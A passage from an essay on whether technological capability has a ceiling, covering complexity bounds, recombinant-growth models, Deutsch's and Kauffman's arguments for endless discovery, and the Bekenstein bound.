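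Mathematicians now know the limit for matrix multiplication much more exactly. The method students learn takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers). By August 2026 Google DeepMind had reduced the exponent to 2.37117, and in October OpenAI reached 2.25. In November, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least *n*<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent can go no lower. Gasarch, who wrote the post, had wondered whether 2.25 was the best possible, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Engineers may still find faster methods for matrices of ordinary size, because the exponent only describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices.

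A similar result came that week for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* measurements. OpenAI proved that the minimum for a large class of methods grows roughly as *N*√(log *N*), as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. If the constants were equal, transforming a million measurements would take about 4.5 times fewer operations at this minimum than with the standard method.

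But a limit that people assume without proof can turn out not to exist. In 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The exponential-time hypothesis was that the time this takes must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. Computer scientists had derived many other limits from it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false by finding a faster method. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that this gives nothing new for many other hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. The method may have no practical value even for 3-SAT. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat existing software.

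The largest open question about such limits is whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Fortnow's example from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the head of Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a search method much better than trying every group. Fortnow is convinced that P ≠ NP and doubts he will live to see a proof. Aaronson also thinks that P ≠ NP but feels that a proof "is not far".

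Either answer to the P versus NP question could have little effect on technology. Fortnow explains that P might equal NP, but the method that proves it could be too slow for anyone to use. If P ≠ NP, existing software might still handle all the cases people care about. He asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do in other ways.

### Codes and prime numbers

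Codebreaking is an exception because new mathematics alone can give someone a new capability. Encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to reverse. Nobody has proved that reversing them must be slow, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed.

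On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish the methods and do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards, which use different mathematics, by the first half of 2027.

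The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So the discovery brought people closer to an existing limit on capability without raising it. The new capability may also be short-lived, because once everyone has switched to the newer standards, the weaknesses will matter mostly for old messages that somebody has kept. It also differs from a gain in control over nature, because when one side becomes better able to read messages, the other becomes less able to keep them secret.

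The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a greater mathematical achievement, but its consequences are less obvious. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved a generalized version using the company's models. The proof is 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step using several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

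The proof brings no evident new capability partly because people could already act as if the hypothesis were true. For example, encryption software often needs large primes. If the generalized hypothesis holds, a test from the 1970s can determine with certainty whether a 2,048-bit number is prime in about 4 million rounds. But 40 rounds with randomly chosen values already leave a chance of less than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> that a given non-prime will pass, so programmers did not need to wait for a proof.

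The proof, or the methods in it, may still turn out to be useful. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a military use for number theory. Within forty years, cryptographers had built public-key encryption on it.

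## Can recombining ideas produce new technology without limit?

One reason to think technology might never run out is that inventors make most new things by combining old ones, and each invention then becomes an ingredient for others. The printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper and ink with a wine press. The number of possible combinations grows so much faster than the number of ingredients that nobody will ever try them all. But it is much harder to show that the untried combinations include anything better than what people already have.

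### More combinations than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on this idea. A stock of *A* ideas contains *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs, because each idea can pair with *A* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Suppose researchers can test 5,000 pairs a year:

| Ideas | Possible pairs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
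| 10 | 45 | 3 days |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 100 years |

Matt Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas and supposes that 1% of pairs work and that each test costs $1 million. In each round, researchers test every new pair and add the successes to the stock of ideas. The sixth round has 1.6 million new pairs, which would cost about 8% of 2020 US output to test. The seventh has 153 million, which would cost about seven times a year's output.

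From then on, more combinations make no difference. Suppose researchers have a budget *R* and spend it equally on *H* untested pairs. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that spending *x* on a pair turns it into a useful idea, so they get *H* × *p*(*R*/*H*) useful ideas. When *H* is huge, they spend very little on each pair, and for small amounts the chance of success is roughly proportional to the spending, so *p*(*x*) ≈ *cx*. The number of useful ideas is then

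*H* × *c* × *R*/*H* = *cR*.

*H* cancels out, leaving only the budget and the success rate per dollar. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is mainly "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

If *c* is constant and research gets a fixed share of output, knowledge and output can grow together at a steady rate forever. But *c* can't be inferred from the number of possible pairs, and if ideas become harder to combine, growth can stop. Steady growth also requires the research budget to keep rising. If limits on energy eventually stopped output from growing, researchers would find a constant number of ideas per year, an ever-smaller percentage of the stock. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) shows that an economy can stagnate much earlier, with plenty of combinations left, if it starts with so little capital that research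 is never worth paying for.

### Progress as the best draw so far

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas but doesn't measure how good they are. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones repeats a story in which George Akerlof objected that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream". Jones therefore treats each combination as a recipe whose quality is a random draw from a probability distribution. In his model, people use only the best recipe they have found, so technology improves only when a new recipe is better than all the earlier ones.

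Let *Q*(*x*) be the chance that a single recipe has a quality above *x*. The chance that none of *K* independent recipes exceeds *x* is (1 − *Q*(*x*))<sup>*K*</sup>. If *x* is the quality that one recipe in *K* exceeds, that chance is (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*K*</sup>, or about 37% for large *K*. This *x* is therefore a reasonable guide to the quality of the best of *K* recipes, whatever the distribution.

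Now suppose that quality has an exponential tail, *Q*(*x*) = *e*<sup>−*θx*</sup>, where a larger *θ* means that good recipes are rarer. Setting this equal to 1/*K* gives

*x* = ln *K* / *θ*.

The logarithm makes progress very slow. With *θ* = 1, the best of a thousand recipes has a quality of about 7, and the best of a million about 14. But a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, so *K* = 2<sup>*N*</sup> and

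*x* = *N* ln 2 / *θ*.

The best quality is now proportional to the number of ingredients, so if the stock of ingredients grows by 2% a year, quality does too. Better recipes rapidly become harder to find, but the number of recipes also grows rapidly, and the two effects cancel.

This cancellation depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good recipes become rare. The following table gives the quality that one recipe in 2<sup>*N*</sup> exceeds, for standard versions of six distributions:

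| Distribution of quality | 10 ingredients | 100 ingredients | 1,000 ingredients | If ingredients grow exponentially, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 1,000 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>301</sup> | explodes |
| Lognormal | 22 | 97,000 | 10<sup>16</sup> | explodes |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 69 | 693 | grows exponentially |
| Normal | 3.1 | 11.5 | 37 | grows exponentially, at half the rate |
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 | grows by a constant amount per year |
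| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 9.99 | 10 | 10 | levels off |

The number of recipes is the same in every row. With the uniform distribution, 1,000 ingredients still give 10<sup>301</sup> recipes, almost all of them untried, but they are practically useless because none can have a quality above 10. Jones's theorem about the best draw covers distributions with a maximum, as he notes, but his result about endless growth assumes that quality has no upper limit.

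We can't tell from past growth whether quality has a maximum. Suppose quality has an exponential tail with *θ* = 1, except that nothing can exceed 100. If the number of ingredients rises by 2% a year from 20 to 140, economists will see almost a century of steady growth. The best quality will then be 97, almost exactly what it would be with no maximum, but growth will nearly stop within a few years after that.

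Data can still rule out some shapes for the tail. With a Pareto tail, a new best recipe is usually a large improvement, so a constant number of valuable ideas per year is enough for steady growth. Improvements are small with an exponential or normal tail, so the number of valuable ideas has to keep rising. US inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the Pareto tail, but they received 186,000 in 2019. A measure of breakthrough patents also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Changes in patent law may explain some of these increases, but Jones seems right that the data favour the thinner tails, though they cover only the qualities reached so far.

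Performance on some tasks certainly has a maximum, as it does for programs scored by percentage. A lamp can't turn more than 100% of its electricity into light, however many materials its designers combine.

### Who tests all the recipes?

Jones and Weitzman disagree about how much effort searching takes. In Jones's model, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and researchers somehow evaluate them all. With 266 ingredients there are about 10<sup>80</sup> recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Including or leaving out an ingredient is like setting one bit of a program, so the earlier energy limit on testing every program also applies to recipes. A civilization would be unable to test them all beyond about 305 ingredients.

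If every test had a cost, an economy growing exponentially could increase the number of tests no faster than exponentially. If the distribution of quality had an exponential tail, the best quality would then rise by a constant amount per year, so its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

Jones replies that researchers can quickly dismiss useless combinations such as chicken ice cream, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Some evidence suggests that good combinations are predictable. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the language of patents shifts in statistically detectable ways up to two decades before inventors first combine two technologies.

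But this reply conflicts with the assumption in Jones's derivation that each recipe's quality is independent of the others. To skip a recipe without looking at it, researchers must infer its quality from similar recipes. Jones thinks the result would probably still hold if the correlation in quality fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he leaves this for later work.

### The adjacent possible

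The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that people could make next from what already exists the "adjacent possible". He also argues that nobody can list future possibilities in advance, but one can try to count them. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for the number of objects *M*<sub>t</sub> at step *t*:

*M*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *μ*)*M*<sub>t</sub> + Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> C(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *i*).

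Here *μ* is the fraction of objects that disappear at each step, C(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects out of *M*<sub>t</sub>, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of those combinations that produce something new. The sum covers combinations of every size, from pairs up to all *M*<sub>t</sub> objects together.

If every combination works and nothing disappears, the formula becomes *M*<sub>t+1</sub> = 2<sup>*M*<sub>t</sub></sup> − 1. Starting from 2 objects, the sequence is 3, 7, 127 and then about 10<sup>38</sup>. The next number has roughly 10<sup>38</sup> digits.

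If only 1% of combinations work, the number of objects grows slowly for a long time before it grows quickly. Two objects have one combination, so the model at first adds a hundredth of an object per step. Three objects have four combinations, and ten have 1,013. The number of objects takes 85 steps to pass ten billion, and more than half of those steps are spent getting from two objects to three.

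Each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, so the next one takes at most half as long to appear. If the first takes time *t*, the whole infinite sequence appears within *t* + *t*/2 + *t*/4 + … = 2*t*. The equation therefore reaches infinity in a finite time if time is continuous, but never does if time moves in separate steps, because each step adds only a finite number.

In another variant, objects can also improve on their own, by 1% per step. Growth then looks exponential until it explodes at around step 210, when there are only about 17 objects. An explosion can thus follow steady growth without warning, as the maximum did in the earlier example.

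Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to argue that an industrial revolution was certain to happen eventually, after a very long period of slow change. This matches the historical pattern of slow change followed by a takeoff, but income per person has grown fairly steadily for the past century instead of ever faster, so something must be slowing the process down.

Obsolescence could keep recombination from causing explosive growth in the number of inventions. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, found that the explosion disappears if old inventions drop out of use quickly enough. For example, if inventors combine only the latest thousand inventions, they always have 499,500 pairs to work with, so the total number of inventions grows by a constant amount each year. If old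 inventions drop out of use more gradually, the explosion can still happen.

The more important limit is probably effort, as in Weitzman's model. The equation has no terms for inventors, materials or energy. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a term for the limited number of inventors, but have not worked it out. Without one, the equation describes explosive growth in the number of things somebody could try, and it soon gives more objects than there are particles to make them from. It also has no measure of quality, so the number would grow just as fast if every new object were only a slight variation on an existing one.

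### What patents show

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, such as the use of certain superconductors in measuring devices. Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents have at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

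New patent codes have become much rarer since about 1870, but new combinations of codes have not. For almost two centuries, about 60% of new patents have introduced a combination that no earlier patent had. The roughly 161,000 codes can form 13 billion pairs, more than a thousand times the number of patents, and there are far more combinations of three or more codes. Old technologies also stay in use. Only 1% of codes have ever gone more than seven years without appearing in a new patent, which suggests that obsolescence is not the main limit on invention.

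This is strong evidence that inventors recombine existing technologies and are not about to run out of combinations. Whether it supports Jones's model depends on what counts as an ingredient, because the model needs the number of ingredients to keep growing exponentially. The patent record counts against the model if the codes are the ingredients, but fits it much better if every invention is an ingredient, as Jones intends.

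Youn and colleagues say that their study does not address the quality of inventions. Other researchers have had trouble linking new combinations to important discoveries. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes an analysis of 2,384 nanotechnology patents in which truly new topics came more often from searching within a field than from combining distant fields. In about 230,000 physics papers, standard measures of new combinations had little connection with Nobel Prize-winning work. Novelty is therefore a poor proxy for quality, which determines whether technology has a limit.

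### Recombination by AI

AI could help researchers find good combinations of ideas in fields they don't know. But Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, argue that too much automation would make research less original. In their model, companies choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but are more valuable when they work. AI makes them more likely to succeed, but it also helps competitors replace successful inventions sooner.

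The model predicts that companies first attempt more distant combinations as AI takes over more tasks, and then less distant ones. With full automation the distance falls to zero. This follows from how Bazzichi and colleagues define the power of AI in research:

*λ* = *m*<sup>*φ*</sup> *a*<sup>*κ*</sup> (1 − *a*)<sup>1−*κ*</sup>,

where *m* is the AI's productivity, *a* is the share of tasks it does, and *φ* and *κ* are constants between 0 and 1. If *κ* is ½, the part that depends on *a* is 0.5 when AI does half the tasks, 0.3 at 90%, 0.1 at 99% and zero at 100%. However productive the AI is, the formula makes it useless without people.

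Bazzichi and colleagues justify this by saying that AI tends to search where data are plentiful and gives competing companies the same suggestions. Both are real risks, but they don't show that fully automated research would produce nothing new. They also cite Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on materials scientists, which MIT disavowed in 2025 because it had no confidence in the data. The formula already looks wrong for mathematics, where AI supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm with almost no human help. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe a rival model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI encourages researchers to fill gaps in existing knowledge when its abilities are modest and to explore when it is more capable.

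According to Clancy's essay, Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl modelled a different problem, in which researchers become worse at searching as the number of combinations rises, so progress slows. AI can postpone this, but they argue that there will eventually be more combinations than any AI could search.

In Weitzman's model, AI can raise both the research budget *R* and the success rate *c*, and in Jones's model it can evaluate more recipes. None of these changes the quality of the best possible recipe, so if quality has a maximum, better AI would make technology level off sooner.

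### A whole economy per atom

A separate objection to endless growth is that the universe within reach is finite. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would then be

1.02<sup>8200</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>

times its present size. A high estimate of the number of atoms in the Milky Way is 5 × 10<sup>69</sup>, and nobody could reach another galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies as large as today's. If the economy doubled every year, it would pass this point within 250 years. Karnofsky thinks it much more likely that people will run out of new insights and resources first.

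Jason Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, argues that natural resources do not limit growth, because knowledge turns materials into resources. Uranium, for example, was of little use until physicists learned to split its atoms. This is a good answer to fears about running out of a particular material, but more knowledge would not increase the number of atoms in the galaxy.

A stronger reply is that value need not depend on the number of atoms used. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports that some readers asked why people could not keep improving their lives through creativity, without using more materials. They have a point, since a course of antibiotics weighs a few grams, yet no amount of money could have bought one in the eighteenth century. Comparing the sizes of economies thousands of years apart may not make sense when one has goods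 that the other could not produce at any price.

But this reply works only if value per atom can rise forever, which is a much stronger claim than that it can rise a long way. If value depends on how matter is arranged, including the matter in the minds that enjoy it, then a limited amount of matter and energy has a best arrangement, just as a finite machine has a best program. In an online discussion of *This can't go on*, one of Anders Sandberg's co-authors makes the related argument that the physics of emulating human brains as efficiently as possible sets a fairly low limit on exponential growth beyond 10,000 years.

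Nobody knows how valuable the best arrangement would be, and counting the arrangements doesn't help, for the same reason that counting recipes doesn't. But exponential growth would reach any fixed maximum fairly soon. Even if the maximum were a billion times higher than expected, growth of 2% a year would take only about a thousand years longer to reach it.

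## Why do some thinkers expect discovery never to end?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, agrees with Bostrom that people can attain whatever is possible, but he thinks there will always be more to discover. Stuart Kauffman, the biologist who proposed the idea of the adjacent possible, argues that nobody can list the possible uses of things in advance, so there is no fixed set of inventions to complete. Both may be right that new discoveries will keep coming for an extremely long time, but neither shows that capability will grow without limit.

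### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that with the right knowledge, people could achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid. He reasons that if no amount of knowledge would let anyone perform a certain transformation, that would be a regularity in nature. Laws of nature explain such regularities, so they would forbid the transformation.

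In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a podcast interview, Sam Harris asked David Deutsch whether his claim was just a clever tautology. Harris imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know how to operate, but everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch replied that the laws of physics set this limit, because no knowledge could turn those materials into surgical instruments. But if people could *never* leave the solar system, he said, some unknown constant of nature would have to stop them, and we have no reason to believe in one.

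This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds. If a shortage of time or materials counts as a limit set by the laws of nature, those laws may forbid a great deal. Deutsch's argument doesn't establish how much, so it is compatible with a low limit on technology.

The right knowledge may also be impossible to find. Suppose somebody encrypts a file with a random 1,000-bit key and destroys every copy of the key. Anyone who had the key could open the file, so the laws of nature don't forbid opening it. But if the only method is to try keys, finding the right one would take more than 10<sup>150</sup> steps even on a quantum computer. Deutsch accepts a similar limit in mathematics. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an interview with Sean Carroll, he grants that much of mathematics can't be discovered, but he conjectures that people can discover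 all the interesting parts, which are also infinite. It is as hard to test whether a part of mathematics is interesting as it is to test whether a capability is important in Bostrom's conjecture.

Deutsch's case for endless discovery also depends on the claim that every solution raises new problems. Antibiotics cured infections, for example, but then bacteria became resistant and doctors had to find out how. When the science writer John Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether he believed in a final theory of physics, he said no, because he guesses that deeper theories "will always reveal still deeper problems". On this view, people will always be near the beginning of discovery, however much they learn. Freeman Dyson, who reviewed Deutsch's book for The New York Review of Books, summed it up as "no final solutions and no final impossibilities".

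Deutsch and Bostrom therefore both assume that people can attain what is possible, but they disagree about whether the possibilities run out. Bostrom's box of sand has a finite volume and eventually fills up, whereas Deutsch thinks people can keep making progress without limit. He does not predict that they will, because they might destroy themselves or choose to stop.

Even if problems never run out, capability might level off. Suppose the first discovery adds ½ to some measure of capability, the next adds ¼, the next ⅛, and so on. The total never reaches 1, however many discoveries are made. If they instead add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total has no limit, although it takes 12,367 discoveries to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. Every solution could raise a new problem in both cases. Whether capability levels off depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and Deutsch's argument doesn't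 show that.

### Constructor theory

Deutsch has since tried to rebuild physics around the division between the possible and the impossible. Physicists usually predict what will happen to a system from its present state and the laws of motion. Deutsch (2012) proposes in *Constructor Theory* that the basic laws should instead specify which transformations can be caused to happen, which cannot, and why.

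A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again. A catalyst is a good example, and a factory an approximate one. A task is a set of allowed inputs, each paired with the outputs that would count as success. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. No real factory is perfect, but its task is possible if one could always build a better factory.

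Thinking this way can save effort. An inventor who blames a weak axle for the failure of a perpetual motion machine may spend years improving the axle, unless they learn that the task itself is impossible.

Constructor theory resembles Bostrom's idea of a basic capability, because both concern what can be done, not which device does it. But constructor theory's laws do not mention time, as Deutsch and Marletto (2025) explain in *Constructor theory of time*. A task could therefore be possible but take too long to be useful.

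*Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) also discusses a universal constructor, a programmable machine that could perform every possible task. Nobody has proved that one could exist. If it could, hardware development would have a natural end, and all later technology would consist of programs. Deutsch told Carroll that the machine would have to be perfectly obedient, so people would still have to invent the programs. A civilization with such a machine would be mature in Bostrom's sense only if it could quickly find the programs it needed.

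Under the composition principle, a proposed law of constructor theory, any combination of possible tasks is also possible. According to Marletto and colleagues, this means that the laws of motion do not limit how deep a computer's recursion can go. In recursion, a program runs a copy of itself on a smaller part of the problem, and each level normally needs some memory, so the principle appears to require unlimited memory. If the reachable universe can store only a finite number of bits, the principle is either false or needs an exception. Constructor theory is therefore not independent evidence against a ceiling, because the composition principle is close to an assumption that no ceiling exists.

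### Kauffman's screwdriver

Jones models growth as a search for the best combinations of ingredients from a given list. Kauffman objects that nobody could list every use of even one ingredient. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he gives the example of a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint or prop up a window. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) adds that one could tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman argues that the uses are indefinite in number and, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no algorithm can list them all or search for a new one.

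He thinks evolution works the same way. A molecule in a cell may turn out to help with something it did not evolve for, and natural selection then preserves the new use. Each new use changes what else would be useful, so the possibilities keep changing. He also tells a story about engineers trying to build a tractor. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis they put it on, until one engineer realised that the engine block was rigid enough to be the chassis.

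Kauffman's conclusion about algorithms is too strong. A computer could print every possible text, starting with the shortest, and every use that anyone could describe would eventually appear. The hard part is picking out the descriptions of things that work. Programs can search for new uses with some success. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repurpose everyday objects. It has a model generate six uses for a part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and work out when each would fail. The instructions exclude very rare uses, so the lists are not meant to be complete.

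He seems right that nobody can foresee every use, but a set can be finite even if listing all of it is impossible in practice. Nobody could write down every good joke that is 1,000 characters long, yet with 26 letters and a space there are only about 10<sup>1431</sup> texts of that length. Likewise, the space of possible designs may be limited even if nobody can list everything in it.

### Open-ended search

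Some computer scientists try to build systems that never stop producing new things. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they selected the programs that got closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs succeeded because the robot kept getting stuck in dead ends. Selecting programs that took the robot somewhere new, an approach called novelty search, succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) recommends adapting novelty search because most ways of generating research ideas with AI still assume fixed goals.

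The maze experiment is good evidence that aiming directly at a goal can be a poor way to reach it. But the maze's walls limited how many new places there were to go. Lehman and Stanley also tried a version with an opening in the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely. Novelty search then hardly ever found the exit, because it had endless new places to explore and almost all of them were useless.

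Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a formal definition of an open-ended system. Suppose an observer sees the first *t* things that the system produces and then predicts the *T*th. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

- for any *t* and any later *T*, there is an even later *T*′ with *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) > *ℓ*(*t*, *T*), so its products keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knew at *t*;
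- *ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) < *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, so seeing more of them helps.

Television static fails the second condition because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next picture. Hughes and colleagues argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended and that researchers already had what they needed to build one.

A system could meet both conditions while its capability levelled off. Neither condition requires its products to be useful, and the error could rise forever in shrinking steps, from ½ to ¾ to ⅞. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) sets a more relevant standard. An agent must keep acquiring useful information that continues to improve its performance, and neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions guarantees this. Technology could improve forever only if the world never ran out of such information, and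 a definition can't show that it never will.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems can escape the limits of their training. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a theorem about systems that retrain themselves. If retraining never gives a positive probability to an output that previously had none, the system can never discover anything outside its original range. The theorem may not matter much for language models, which normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, though, a good idea may be so improbable that the model never produces it.

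Experiments have so far given only partial answers. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. Stanley once bred a picture of a car from one of an alien's face. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models replaced the human users. The results looked more open-ended when the models behaved more differently from one another and had a moderate amount of randomness and history to work with. It remained unclear whether the models could match people. Open-endedness is also hard to measure because, as *TerraLingua* (2026) points out, researchers usually have to choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty they didn't think of.

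Deutsch told The Spectator Australia that existing language models are not the way to achieve human-level general AI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he also doubted that artificial evolution had ever created knowledge, because the knowledge might have come from the programmers. He proposed testing this by replacing a working robot's program with random numbers, letting those numbers mutate, and seeing whether the robot ever walks better than before.

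AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 make it hard to maintain that AI can't create knowledge. But mathematicians had long ago posed the most famous of the problems it solved, so the results are weaker evidence that AI can keep finding new problems worth solving, which Deutsch's view requires.

### The finite-state argument

The strongest objection to endless growth uses physics that Deutsch himself has written about. In ordinary quantum field theory, a region of space can hold unlimited information. But Deutsch (2004), in *Qubit Field Theory*, says that Bekenstein's bound gives strong reason to think the amount is finite. In the version of the bound that depends on surface area, a region with area *A* has at most

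*N* = exp(*c*<sup>3</sup>*A* / 4*ħG*)

states that anyone could tell apart. For a sphere with a radius of one metre, this is enough for about 1.7 × 10<sup>70</sup> bits. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as cosmologists expect, a civilization in the far future will be confined within a horizon about 17 billion light years away. The formula then gives about 5 × 10<sup>122</sup> bits.

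The earlier argument about programs on a finite machine therefore also applies to everything in the region. On any measure of capability that depends only on the region's state, a civilization could improve its score at most *N* − 1 times.

The bound is not completely established. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) notes that the version physicists have proved does not fully capture Bekenstein's original idea, and the case for the area version rests largely on thought experiments about black holes.

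When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a similar objection to him, Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about once a decade and that nobody knows what happens at the smallest scales. He guesses that there is no limit on computation. Cosmology could change again, but its last big change, the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, counted against his guess. In 1979 Dyson had calculated that life in a forever-cooling universe could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy, by thinking ever more slowly and sleeping for longer and longer. The physicist Frank Tipler's scheme instead relied on the universe collapsing, with its inhabitants thinking ever faster as it did. If the acceleration continues, the universe won't collapse, and space will stop cooling at a temperature slightly above absolute zero, so neither scheme would work.

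Deutsch also told Patel that a limit would not affect his worldview, because people could still choose whether to fill the available bits with mathematics, music or something nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason not to find a finite future depressing. But Deutsch comes close to conceding the point about capability, since he is describing variety within a limit.

A better reply is that capability has no fixed measure, because people's values and aims will keep improving too. But if standards can change freely, endless improvement is easy. Hemlines could go up and down forever, and each change would be an improvement by the taste of the day. Real progress requires later standards to be better than earlier ones, and a civilization can improve its standards only finitely many times, because it has to store them in the same finite memory as everything else.

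Kauffman could answer that a list of physical states is not a list of uses. According to *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024), he thinks the space of possible states itself evolves. This is a sensible description of an economy, where new goods bring new prices and jobs. But the atoms in a bounded region have the same possible arrangements whether or not anyone has thought of a use for them, so one arrangement is still the best, even if nobody could recognise it.

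If the cosmology is right, discovery has a limit. We can't tell from the argument how far away that limit is, and it could be so far that Deutsch's description fits the next billion years.

### What each side predicts

The disagreement has some consequences that people could in principle observe:

| | Reachable ceiling | Deutsch | Kauffman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two old civilizations that developed separately | Have nearly the same important capabilities, even if one is a billion years older | Agree about what both have studied, but the older one is far ahead | Have found different uses for things and drifted apart |
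| Gains on a fixed task | Shrink, and important new tasks become rare | Shrink, but people move on to better problems | Shrink, but new uses create new tasks |
| Capabilities of a kind nobody had imagined | Become rare | Keep appearing | Keep appearing |

If young civilizations' technologies became more alike, that wouldn't help decide between Bostrom's view and Deutsch's, since both expect people to find the same truths. Comparing old civilizations of different ages would be more useful, but astronomers haven't found any. Researchers could run a small-scale test with AI by giving isolated groups of agents the same starting knowledge and checking whether their inventions become more alike over time. If they did, that would count against Kauffman's view, but it would be weak evidence that discovery has a limit, because the agents might share the same blind spots.

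Shrinking gains on one task are also poor evidence, because all three views predict them. Lamps are nearing their maximum efficiency, but engineers have found other uses for light, such as carrying data through glass fibres and reshaping the cornea. It would be more informative to know whether important new tasks like these are becoming rarer.

How often inventions surprise people is probably the best test of the view that discovery never ends. In a passage quoted on the blog Psybertron, Deutsch writes that knowledge can grow without limit only if its future content is unpredictable. People wanted to fly, cure diseases and talk over long distances for centuries before they could, but hardly anyone would have thought to wish for the method cryptographers published in 1976, which lets two strangers agree on a secret while everybody listens. If historians compared old predictions with later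 inventions and found that such surprises had become rare while research was still thriving, that would count against Deutsch and Kauffman's view.

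## Is falling research productivity a sign of a nearby ceiling?

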